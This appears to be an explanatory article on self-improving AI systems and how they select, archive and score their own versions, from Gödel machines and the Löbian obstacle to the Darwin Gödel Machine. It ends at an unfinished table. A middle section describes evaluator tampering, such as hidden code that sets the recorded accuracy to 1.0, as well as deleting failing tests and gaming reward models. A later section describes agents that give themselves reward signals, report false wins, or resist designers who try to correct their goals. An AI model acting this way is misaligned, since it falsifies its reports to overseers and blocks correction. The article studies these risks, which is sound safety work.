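# AI systems that rewrite their own selection procedure, archive rules or fitness criteria

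## How a self-improvement loop decides what to keep

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to its own program, tests each changed version and keeps some to build on. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that could design more capable successors, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates the first concrete algorithms to the 1980s. For a long time, such programs were held back because they had to search through low-level code or raw network weights. Language models eased the problem because they can read a program and write sensible edits to it.

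In most of these systems, people wrote the rules for testing, keeping and building on changes, and the system cannot edit those rules. A few designs let the system edit some of them: how it picks the next version to work on, which old versions it stores, or what counts as an improvement.

Many current systems edit the harness rather than the language model itself. The harness is the code around the model that supplies tools, memory, control flow and, in some systems, test routines. The outer loop is the procedure that picks which version of the harness to change, tests the result and decides what to keep. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split this loop into seven steps (select, rollout, analyze, mutate, validate, gate and record) so that they could study several of them separately. Fewer steps are enough to follow one change through the whole loop.

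### One change, followed through the loop

A hypothetical coding agent, version 0, repairs bugs in software repositories. It can open files but cannot search them. It fixes 20 of the 50 bugs in a benchmark, a score of 0.40.

The meta agent is the part of the system that proposes and writes changes to the system's own code. Here it reads the logs of failed attempts, finds that most ran out of steps while opening files one after another, and writes a search tool. The system with this tool added is version 1. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the part that does the outside work, here bug fixing, the "task agent". The two parts can be separate programs or a single one.

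The evaluator, which can be a program, benchmark or model, then turns a version's behaviour into a score. It runs version 1 on the same 50 bugs, runs the repositories' tests on each repair and counts 23 successes, a score of 0.46. The fitness criterion defines what counts as better, and therefore what the evaluator should measure. For this agent, the criterion is skill at fixing bugs in general, which the evaluator estimates from a sample of only 50. The standard error on a score of 0.40 from 50 tasks is about 0.07, so the gain from 0.40 to 0.46 could easily be luck.

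The acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether the loop adopts or discards a proposed change, has to account for that uncertainty. The simplest gate accepts anything that scores higher than its parent. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent with a more careful gate, kept in a core program that the agent cannot edit. This gate grades each candidate on two sets of tasks, one of them held out, and accepts it only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. Any candidate that gains more than 0.3 is held for human review, presumably because a jump that large is more likely to be a fault than a breakthrough. Version 1 would pass if the search tool also did well enough on the second set of bugs and did not cost too much to run.

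Strict acceptance gates can discard the best candidate. Wang and colleagues replayed the acceptance decisions for sixteen pools of candidates, adding a requirement that a new candidate raise the average success rate and lose little on tasks that the current version already solved. The best candidate survived in fifteen pools under the original gates but in only six under the stricter one. However, a loose gate also keeps many poor candidates. After a correction for the number of versions kept, the stricter gate did worse on one of the two harnesses and better on the other, where the gain came from small sets in which the unmodified starting agent was the best version available.

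Versions that survive go into the archive, the collection of earlier versions from which new ones can be made. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes the archive as a tree in which each entry holds an agent, its score and a link to its parent, and old entries remain available as parents. Suppose the meta agent also went back to version 0 and rewrote its prompt, and the resulting version 2 fixed only 18 bugs, for a score of 0.36. A gate that requires improvement would discard version 2. *RSI-Opt* (2026), a system that improves agents for model training, would keep it because it archives every valid child, even one that scores below its parent.

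Storing a version does not mean using it. Parent selection is the rule that chooses which archived version the loop modifies next, and many systems mix two considerations, a version's score and the number of children it already has. Zhang and colleagues take the average of the three best scores in the archive as a midpoint m. A version with score a and n working children then gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

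and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For the invented archive m is about 0.407, and the rule gives these chances:

| Version | Change | Score | Children | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.40 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 | adds a search tool | 0.46 | 0 | 54% |
| 2 | rewrites the prompt | 0.36 | 0 | 33% |

The search-tool version is the most likely to become the next parent. Version 2 performs worst, but it is more than twice as likely as version 0 to be chosen, because version 0 has already been tried as a parent twice.

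A version's own score is an unreliable guide to what its children will score. Wang and colleagues assembled four pools of four finished agents, had each agent produce three children by the same process and measured the children's gains. In none of the pools did the highest-scoring agent yield the largest average gain. On customer-service tasks in banking, existing selection rules picked the best parent 17.5% of the time with one of two harnesses and 8.8% with the other, compared with 25% expected from random choice. On coding tasks the same rules did much better than chance, at 59.5% and 55.7%. Three children per parent is a small sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but it seems safe to say that no single selection rule suits every kind of task.

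### Three kinds of rule a system might edit

In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "Improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They note that systems differ in which of these decisions they revise and which outer controls stay fixed. This difference matters, for example, when the coding agent's meta agent can also edit the outer loop.

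Suppose the system edits its selection procedure, replacing the formula above with "always take the highest scorer". Version 1 is then the parent every time until another version beats it, and version 2 goes unused. The edit doesn't change any scores (version 1 still fixes 23 bugs), only which version the loop builds on. A later edit can undo it because version 2 is still on disk.

An edit to the archive rules can do lasting damage. If the new rule deletes every version that scores below its parent, the loop loses version 2 and its rewritten prompt, which might have worked well alongside the search tool. Wang and colleagues found a case like this on coding tasks, where the starting agent had a success rate of 69.9%. One group of changes, added alone, lowered the rate to 69.1%, and another lowered it to 68.0%, so this rule would have discarded both. The finished agent, which contained both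 groups, reached 72.6%. Single passes over the benchmark varied by about four points, so the two small drops may be noise.

Now suppose the meta agent changes the fitness criterion from "fixes the bug" to "opens the file that contains the bug". It later produces version 7, which searches so thoroughly that it finds the right file for 45 of the 50 bugs but has steps left to repair only 15. Version 7 would have scored 0.30 under the old criterion, the lowest score in the archive, but it scores 0.90 under the new one. The gate, the archive and the selection formula are unchanged, and they now push the system towards agents that find bugs but don't fix them. Editing the criterion changes what the loop searches for, while editing selection or storage changes how well it searches for good bug fixers.

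When a system rewrites its own fitness criteria, scores from before and after the change measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Changing the test problems is enough to cause this, even if the goal stays the same. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), the benchmark evolves along with agents that write machine-checked mathematical proofs. To compare generations, the experimenters had to test selected agents on a fixed set of 244 problems kept out of the evolution.

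The three kinds of rule overlap. If a selection procedure favoured versions with long prompts, the loop would produce long prompts whatever the evaluator measured, so an edit to selection leaves the loop's aim unchanged only if the new rule still ranks versions by their score. Edits to a gate can also affect more than the archive. Widening the gate's margin for error changes what the loop stores, but replacing the quantity that the gate compares amounts to changing the fitness criterion.

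### The editable boundary

A system's editable boundary separates the parts it may change from the parts it may not. For the coding agent as first described, the search tool lies inside the boundary and the program that runs the tests lies outside. Zhang and colleagues put more inside the boundary than is usual. Their system may rewrite its prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and control flow, in the meta agent as well as the task agent. The evaluator, task data, language model and number of rounds stay outside, as does parent selection in the main experiments. They say they keep these parts fixed for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

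Before grading a candidate, the core program in *Infinity Machine* enforces a boundary on what the edit may change. It checks that the edit changes at most twelve files, all of them permitted, and that the core program's own files still match the originals byte for byte.

The usual argument for pushing the boundary outward is that a fixed meta agent limits how far the system can improve. For example, people might give the coding agent's meta agent a permanent instruction to find the most common cause of failure in the logs and fix it. This works well until the remaining failures have nothing in common, after which the instruction is of little use. A second agent could be added to rewrite that instruction, but people would have written the second agent's instructions too, and those would become the new limit. A third agent would move the limit up another level. Zhang and colleagues describe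 this as an infinite regress of meta-levels. They avoid it by putting the meta agent inside the program it edits, so that it can rewrite itself and needs no level above.

In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) objected that meta learning, the automated search for learning algorithms, still requires people to design the search method. They built small neural networks that can change all of their own weights, with no outside algorithm proposing the changes. Versions that perform better run more often. Starting from random weights, a network took about 40 self-modifications to learn which of two slot-machine arms paid out. On a pole-balancing task, the self-modifying network improved faster than a baseline that made random changes and kept the best result.

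These are toy problems, but the approach is also limited in principle, because "run the better ones more often" is itself a rule that people wrote, and it needs a reward signal to rank the versions. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether the rule counts as a minimal meta-optimizer, but it is hard to see how any system could do without such a rule. Self-reference removes the stack of meta-levels but doesn't settle where to stop. Zhang and colleagues concede that every working system has a fixed boundary somewhere, if only at its hardware, execution environment and objective.

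### Tampering with the score and gaming it

The wider the boundary around what a system can rewrite, the closer that boundary comes to the process that produces its score. There are two ways for a system to raise its score without getting better, and the boundary matters much more for one than for the other.

Evaluator tampering means altering the scoring, recording or selection machinery so that results look better than they are. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, give an example in which two lines of code, hidden among harmless improvements, overwrite the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. If the search-tool edit included those two lines, version 1 would still fix 23 bugs, but it would enter the archive with a perfect score and would probably pass the lines on to its descendants. The definition has to cover more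 than the scoring code because the evaluator in this example worked correctly, and the false number entered at the recording stage.

Metric gaming means raising the score by exploiting weaknesses in an evaluator without altering it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model, the program that scores its answers, associates length with quality. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction for agents that learn from rewards. It defines tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and excludes gaming of the reward function.

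The two also call for different remedies. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) traces evaluator tampering to the scoring script being ordinary code in the same workspace that the agent edits. It detects tampering by checking whether the script has changed and whether the reported score differs from one computed with a clean copy kept elsewhere. Scoring with the clean copy stops the agent from raising its score by editing the script, but it would not help with the long-winded language model, whose answers would get the same inflated score from a clean copy of the reward model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, including systems that met the letter of a task but missed its purpose.

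Giving a system control of its evaluator has some appeal. Suppose the coding agent's tests pass any repair that deletes the faulty feature. A meta agent with access to the tests could add a check that rejects such repairs, but it could also delete a test that its own repairs keep failing. Both are edits to the same file, and the deletion would still be gaming the tests even though the meta agent has permission to edit them. Telling the two apart requires an anchor, a fixed set of human or objective judgments for checking the evaluator, and the anchor has to be outside the boundary of what the system can change.

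The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks systems by autonomy, measured by how much of the improvement loop they close without people. It also holds that every approach depends critically on the reliability of its improvement signal. These two ideas conflict once a system controls the signal. The question for all such designs is whether giving the system more control over the loop adds autonomy, perhaps with better performance, or mainly lets the system influence its own scores.

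The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead relies on benchmark tests, inside a fixed loop written by people. Eurisko, from the 1980s, could rewrite its problem-solving heuristics, and the much more recent Gödel Agent revises its own operating logic. EvoX revises its selection rules during the search, whereas Hyperagents does this only in a preliminary experiment outside its main runs. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators during the search.

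## The Gödel machine: self-changes accepted by proof

The hypothetical coding agent adopted its search tool after a gain that could have been luck. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a machine that rewrites itself only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a formal system can contain statements about itself. The design is theoretical, and Schmidhuber revised the paper until December 2006. It is an extreme case because almost all of the machine's software is open to editing and the proof requirement is stricter than any benchmark.

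### The parts of the machine

The machine has a single life of T time steps. At step t, its whole memory is a string of bits, s(t), and the state of the outside world is Env(t). The memory includes the software, which at the start consists of two programs that share the computer's time. The initial problem solver interacts with the outside world. It can be any ordinary method, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it doesn't have to be good. The proof searcher looks for improvements to all the software, including itself.

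Both programs serve a utility function u, which is the machine's fitness criterion. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is the expected value when the environment follows the probability distribution μ. The machine does not need μ itself, only a set of distributions that contains it. Any other goal that can be defined formally would also work, such as the worst-case reward.

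The proof searcher starts from axioms stored in the software:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One example is that a processor's instruction pointer goes up by one unless the program jumps.
- Reward axioms attach values to inputs and costs to actions and computation. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits reads 11.
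- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to what the machine does.
- Initial-state axioms list the contents of the memory at the start, which include the machine's own code. This involves no circularity, since a program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs print their own source code.
- Utility axioms define u.

The usual axioms of arithmetic and probability complete the list.

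The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, each of which builds a proof line by line. A technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete a line, or add a line recording something observed in the machine's memory. It can also name a candidate replacement program, called switchprog, and trigger a check that the proof is complete. None of these instructions can add an invalid step, so checking a finished proof is trivial.

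Finding a proof is the slow part. In phase i of the search, each proof technique w runs for 2^i × P(w) steps, where P(w) is a starting probability that is higher for shorter programs. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. If technique w can find the proof in f steps, the search takes at most about f / P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal up to a constant factor, but the factor can be enormous. In a language of ten instructions, a technique fifty instructions long has a probability of 10^−50. He hopes that an early rewrite will replace the proof searcher with a faster one.

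### The target theorem

Before it can run switchprog, the machine must prove a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁) ]

The time t₁ is a step in the near future that leaves enough time to check the proof and prepare the switch. The switchbit is a bit of memory, initially 0, that controls whether the switch happens. The symbol ⊕ means "with this change made", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) is the memory as it will be at t₁, except that the switchbit is 1.

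The two sides of the inequality therefore describe the same machine in the same world at the same moment, except for one bit. If the bit is 1, switchprog takes over and may overwrite the rest of the software. If it is 0, the present software keeps solving problems and searching for other rewrites. The inequality means switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

When a proof ends in such a statement, the machine checks that t₁ has not yet passed, sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. It only has to prove which expected utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worthwhile, because the resources used for the one-off edit are negligible over a long life. He also gives a relaxed version of the theorem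 with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine adopt any change that it can prove will not lower expected utility.

### Why an accepted change is globally optimal

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that a machine that takes the first provable improvement does not miss a larger gain by doing so. If the axioms are consistent, running an accepted switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce any alternative. This is because the right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of continuing as before, which includes finding and running any better rewrites the searcher would have reached later, so the inequality already accounts for missing them.

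Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward an hour. It finds rewrite X, which earns 2 units an hour but deletes the proof searcher. Suppose the axioms also imply that the present searcher would need another 10 hours to find rewrite Y, which earns 3 units an hour. Continuing to search is then worth 10 × 1 + 90 × 3 = 280 units and switching to X is worth only 100 × 2 = 200, so the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. A variant of X that left the searcher running at the same speed would be worth 10 × 2 + 90 × 3 = 290 units, and the machine could accept it.

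A rewrite is "globally optimal" only among those that this searcher would find from these axioms in the time left, as ranked by this utility function. The comparison also makes proofs harder. In the example, the machine's discoveries over ten hours were given in advance, but a proof for a real machine would need an upper limit on the value of discoveries it hasn't yet made.

Schmidhuber argues that the theorem also removes the infinite regress of meta-levels. The value of a rewrite includes the value of all later rewrites it makes possible, so a proof about one change covers the changes that follow from it.

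### Rewriting the searcher, the axioms and the utility function

A switchprog may overwrite everything except a few items reserved for the hardware, such as the clock, so the acceptance gate and the fitness criterion are both editable. Schmidhuber expects most edits to the proof searcher to be modest, such as a faster subroutine or a different share of computing time. But if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as quickly as possible, the machine may delete the searcher altogether. It may also add theorems derived from its axioms to the axiom set, or replace the axioms with them. It may change its utility function and the target theorem, provided that it can prove the new versions better according to the old ones.

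In all these cases the machine evaluates a rewrite by the criteria in force before the rewrite. Suppose the coding agent is a Gödel machine with 100 hours left, and u counts the bugs it will repair in that time. It currently repairs 2 bugs and opens 10 files an hour. A candidate switchprog would replace u with u′, which counts files opened and is much easier to satisfy. After the switch, the machine would open 60 files an hour and repair no bugs.

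| Measure | Continue | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Old utility u (bugs repaired) | 200 | 0 |
| New utility u′ (files opened) | 1,000 | 6,000 |

By the new measure, switching is six times better than continuing. But the target theorem uses the old utility function on both sides, so the machine would have to prove that 0 is greater than 200. If its axioms are true, no such proof exists. Schmidhuber gives the same answer to the objection that the machine might adopt a "bogus" utility function that promises big rewards.

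The machine could accept some replacements for its utility function u. If calculating u takes up computing time, the machine might find a quicker formula that ranks every action in the same way. If the time saved let it repair 205 bugs instead of 200, it could adopt the new formula. The machine can rewrite its fitness criterion like any other code, but only when the rewrite serves the aim that people first gave it.

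### Why useful proofs are hard to obtain

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will miss some real improvements. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of those may be target theorems. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Rice's theorem also implies that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute.

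Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proved a related limit on testing. No general procedure can take any two programs and produce a finite list of inputs such that, if the programs agree on the list, they agree on every input. If the programs are known to differ, a procedure can produce such a list by searching for an input on which they disagree, which it is certain to find.

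Schmidhuber replies that such results concern infinite classes of programs, whereas a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He adds that where no proof exists, people cannot do much either. The first point fairly answers the impossibility theorems, but the second is less convincing, because people rarely prove that a change to a program helps. An engineer would try the search tool on more bugs and keep it if the gain held up, but a Gödel machine cannot adopt the tool until it has a proof.

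A proof about the search tool would need axioms about future bugs and about how the agent's language model will use the tool. The hardware axioms determine what the model computes, but deriving a useful statement about its success on future tasks from them looks hopeless at present. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) also say the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof, and they accept changes on statistical evidence instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine keep the name but rely on tests.

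When asked whether automated theorem proving was too hard, Schmidhuber pointed to important results that already depended on it, such as the four colour theorem. His answer is much stronger now that language-model agents write machine-checked proofs. But a better prover helps only when someone has stated the question formally with true premises, and nobody has done this for most changes to real agents.

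### How a false axiom passes through the proof

The global optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which is a weaker condition than being true. Suppose the coding agent's axioms include the false claim that a repair passes the tests only if it fixes the bug. Deleting the faulty feature also passes the tests and takes a tenth of the time. The machine can prove from the test code that deletions pass, and then from the axiom that they fix bugs. It concludes that a program that deletes features will fix ten times as many bugs, and it switches to that program. The proof is valid, so it passes the check, but the machine now does worse by its own utility function.

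Observation gives only limited protection against a false axiom. The machine can add what it reads in its memory, including inputs from the world, to a proof as a theorem, but the false axiom remains. An observation that contradicts an axiom may make the problem worse, because in standard logic a contradiction makes every statement provable, including the target theorem for a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, since an event with a probability of 99% can fail to happen without contradicting anything. He thinks a realistic machine should also treat its own error-prone hardware probabilistically.

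*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent based on proof must assume arbitrary prior probabilities for its environment, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. That seems right for the outside world, but proof is better justified for the machine's own code, which the axioms can describe exactly. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) draw the same distinction in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, but they found that proof has problems even when it concerns the machine's own code.

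### The Löbian obstacle

Most rewrites would produce a successor that also changes itself on the basis of proofs. To show that such a successor is safe, the machine could try to prove that the successor acts only on statements it has proved, and that those statements are true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the second step.

If a formal system F can prove "if F proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then F can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. When φ is the false statement 0 = 1, trusting itself about φ would require F to prove its own consistency, which Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying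 AI*, which studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents.

Fallenstein and Soares worked through a design close to the Gödel machine. Their agent has a default action and a suggester that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester may propose another action along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's, and the agent takes that action if the proof is valid. Suppose that the proposed action installs a successor of the same design, with its own default. The agent would like to show that the successor will do at least as well as that default:

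1. The successor either takes its default action or acts on a proof.
2. If it takes the default action, it does exactly as well as the default.
3. If it acts on a proof, it does at least as well, as long as what it proved is true.

The agent can establish the first two steps by inspecting the successor's code. The third requires its proof system to prove that whatever it proves is true. If that system is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent cannot prove the third step and rejects even obviously safe rewrites. Adding the step as an axiom does not help, because by Löb's theorem the agent could then prove that every possible action, however bad, is at least as good as the successor's default.

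Too much trust also leads to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or leave its code unchanged and decide again at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. An agent limited to ZFC cannot trust its successor, so it presses the button at once.

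Fallenstein and Soares then apply the argument to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms is consistent. A second problem concerns the right-hand side of the target theorem, which is the value of carrying on without the rewrite. If the machine cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, it cannot rule out that its unmodified self would find a faulty proof and switch to the best possible program by accident. It therefore cannot prove that any given rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

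This weakens Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that later self-changes might be destructive, which is that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful with all later changes taken into account. The target theorem does require this, but proving it means establishing that the successor's proofs can be trusted. Even the faster subroutine seems affected, since finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them helps.

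The obstacle doesn't block every rewrite. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A successor that only presses the lever proves no theorems, so the machine can predict its behaviour directly, and no lucky accident could earn more than the maximum. But a machine that makes this rewrite stops improving itself, and the obstacle is most serious for machines designed to continue.

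### Partial solutions and implementations

The simplest way around the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker proof system than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares describe a hierarchy of systems that starts with ZFC, where each level adds the axiom that the level below can be trusted. An agent seven levels above ZFC can justify seven rewrites before it reaches ZFC. They find a different sequence more promising, in which each system can prove that the next one is right about a restricted class of statements, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t. This lets an agent justify rewrites indefinitely. They adapted the sequence to their own design for agents that discount future rewards, but not to Gödel machines, and they regard the general problem as open.

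*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. This gives up some of the freedom that distinguishes the Gödel machine in return for a successor it can trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two alternatives that remain consistent. Both model knowledge and belief, so it is unclear whether they would help a machine verify code.

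Another option is to give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that estimates how likely statements are, and can revise its estimates, could plausibly trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved that an agent that maximises expected utility and chooses its whole policy in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. However, such an agent has no later decisions to trust. For an agent that decides as it goes along, the proof must also assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in it looks at least as good to the agent. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". A probabilistic system can also trust itself too much, and Fallenstein and Soares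 report that an earlier one fell into the procrastination paradox.

Schmidhuber also tried to get the machine built. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) presents a design that runs a solver and a searcher in parallel. Steunebrink describes an actual implementation as "ongoing work" in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Soares worked. He argues that programmers had largely abandoned self-modifying code because it was error-prone, and that better automated reasoning might make it safe to use again. This is a reasonable case for trying, but it doesn't resolve the Löbian obstacle or supply true axioms about the world.

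### When a rational agent would change its utility function

The Gödel machine rejects an easier utility function because it judges the future by the one it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined what happens to agents that judge differently. In their model, each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function or policy that the agent will have at the next step. They define three kinds of agent by how each values an action. Leaving out the history of past events, the definitions are:

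- Hedonistic: Q = E[ u_next + γ V(π_now) ]
- Ignorant: Q = E[ u_now + γ V(π_now) ]
- Realistic: Q = E[ u_now + γ V(π_next) ]

Q is the value of the action, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. V is the value of what follows if the agent acts on the policy in brackets. The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account how a self-change will affect its own behaviour.

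Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, which is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 in total. If the agent makes the swap along with an ordinary move, it loses interest in chess and earns nothing from the next step on. The three agents value the options as follows:

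| Agent | Keep the utility function | Swap it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | swaps |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | keeps |

Everitt and colleagues proved a result for each of the three kinds of agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that returns 1 at every step is always an optimal policy, since no policy can score higher. In the worst case, the agent then tries only to survive so that it keeps receiving its reward. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

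The third result qualifies Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will want to preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this holds only if the agent can foresee the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals. The Gödel machine is built to do both, but the theorem assumes an agent that already knows what each modification would do. The Gödel machine has to prove this, so it faces the Löbian obstacle.

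The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the information that function receives. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The Gödel machine has the same weakness when its utility is the sum of the reward signals it receives. A rewrite that made the machine send itself those signals would raise the sum, and with accurate axioms the machine might be able to prove that it would.

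Stable goals are also a problem when the original goal is wrong. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. A Gödel machine would keep a mistake in its first utility function unless it could prove that removing it was an improvement according to that same function.

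## The Darwin Gödel Machine: self-changes judged by a fixed human-written loop

A Gödel machine would need a proof that the coding agent's search tool helps before adopting it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a search tool ought to help a coding agent, but whether it does depends on the language model's training and on the task. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a working program that tests each change on a coding benchmark instead of requiring a proof. The paper's first author, Jenny Zhang, later led the work on Hyperagents.

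Every version in the DGM is a coding agent, a Python program built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The same program acts as both task agent and meta agent, because rewriting a coding agent is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that a version with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself. The first version had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could change a file only by overwriting the whole file.

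### One iteration

Each iteration starts with a random draw of parents from the archive, weighted by score and number of children.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent. Its human-written prompt contains the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted repair, and the benchmark's official tests with their results. The model has to propose one improvement that would help with any repository and write it up as a GitHub issue. The prompt also includes advice, such as a warning against loops that might never end.

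The parent receives this issue as an ordinary coding task, except that it edits a copy of its own repository, which becomes the child.

The loop tests each child in stages because a full benchmark run is expensive. The child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. The other benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages and has shorter stages.

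The acceptance gate admits any child that compiles and can still edit a codebase, whatever its score, and discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children had this basic ability. The hypothetical agent's version 2, which scored below its parent, would have entered this archive and stayed there.

The diagnosis step looks risky because o1 sees the official tests, which the coding agent never sees while it works on a task. o1's suggestions could therefore leak answers that the agent then writes into its own code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this. They also argue that the improvements carry over to other models and tasks, but this is true of only some results.

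### The parts that stay fixed

Zhang and colleagues write that the exploration process, meaning archive maintenance and parent selection, "is fixed and not modifiable by the DGM". The loop is ordinary code, so a coding agent could in principle edit it, but they leave this to future work, which Hyperagents later began. They deferred it because a new selection rule can be judged only over a whole search, and they think finding a good one could take exponentially more computing. A single SWE-bench run already took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

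The DGM also cannot edit its diagnosis step. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the DGM depends on this step by asking it to predict which research papers conferences had accepted. With the original diagnosis prompt, written for coding, the DGM's median test score was 0.0. After they rewrote the prompt by hand for the new task, it reached 0.59. Some of that gain came from learning to answer in the right format, but the DGM did not learn even this until they had rewritten the prompt.

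### How the loop picks a parent

The DGM's formula differs from the one in *Hyperagents* mainly in its midpoint, which stays at 0.5. An agent with score a and n working children has the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the midpoint. The second factor reduces the weight to half its original value after the first working child and to a third after the second. Every agent in the archive can be selected unless its score is perfect.

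Suppose the archive holds three agents. Agent A scores 0.50, which is the midpoint, so its sigmoid value is 0.5. It has four children, so its weight is 0.5 / 5 = 0.100. The table shows the same calculation for B and C, along with each weight divided by the total. The last column uses the midpoint from *Hyperagents*, the average of the three best scores, which is about 0.367 here.

| Agent | Score | Children | Sigmoid (midpoint 0.5) | Weight | Chance in the DGM | Chance with the adaptive midpoint |
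|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
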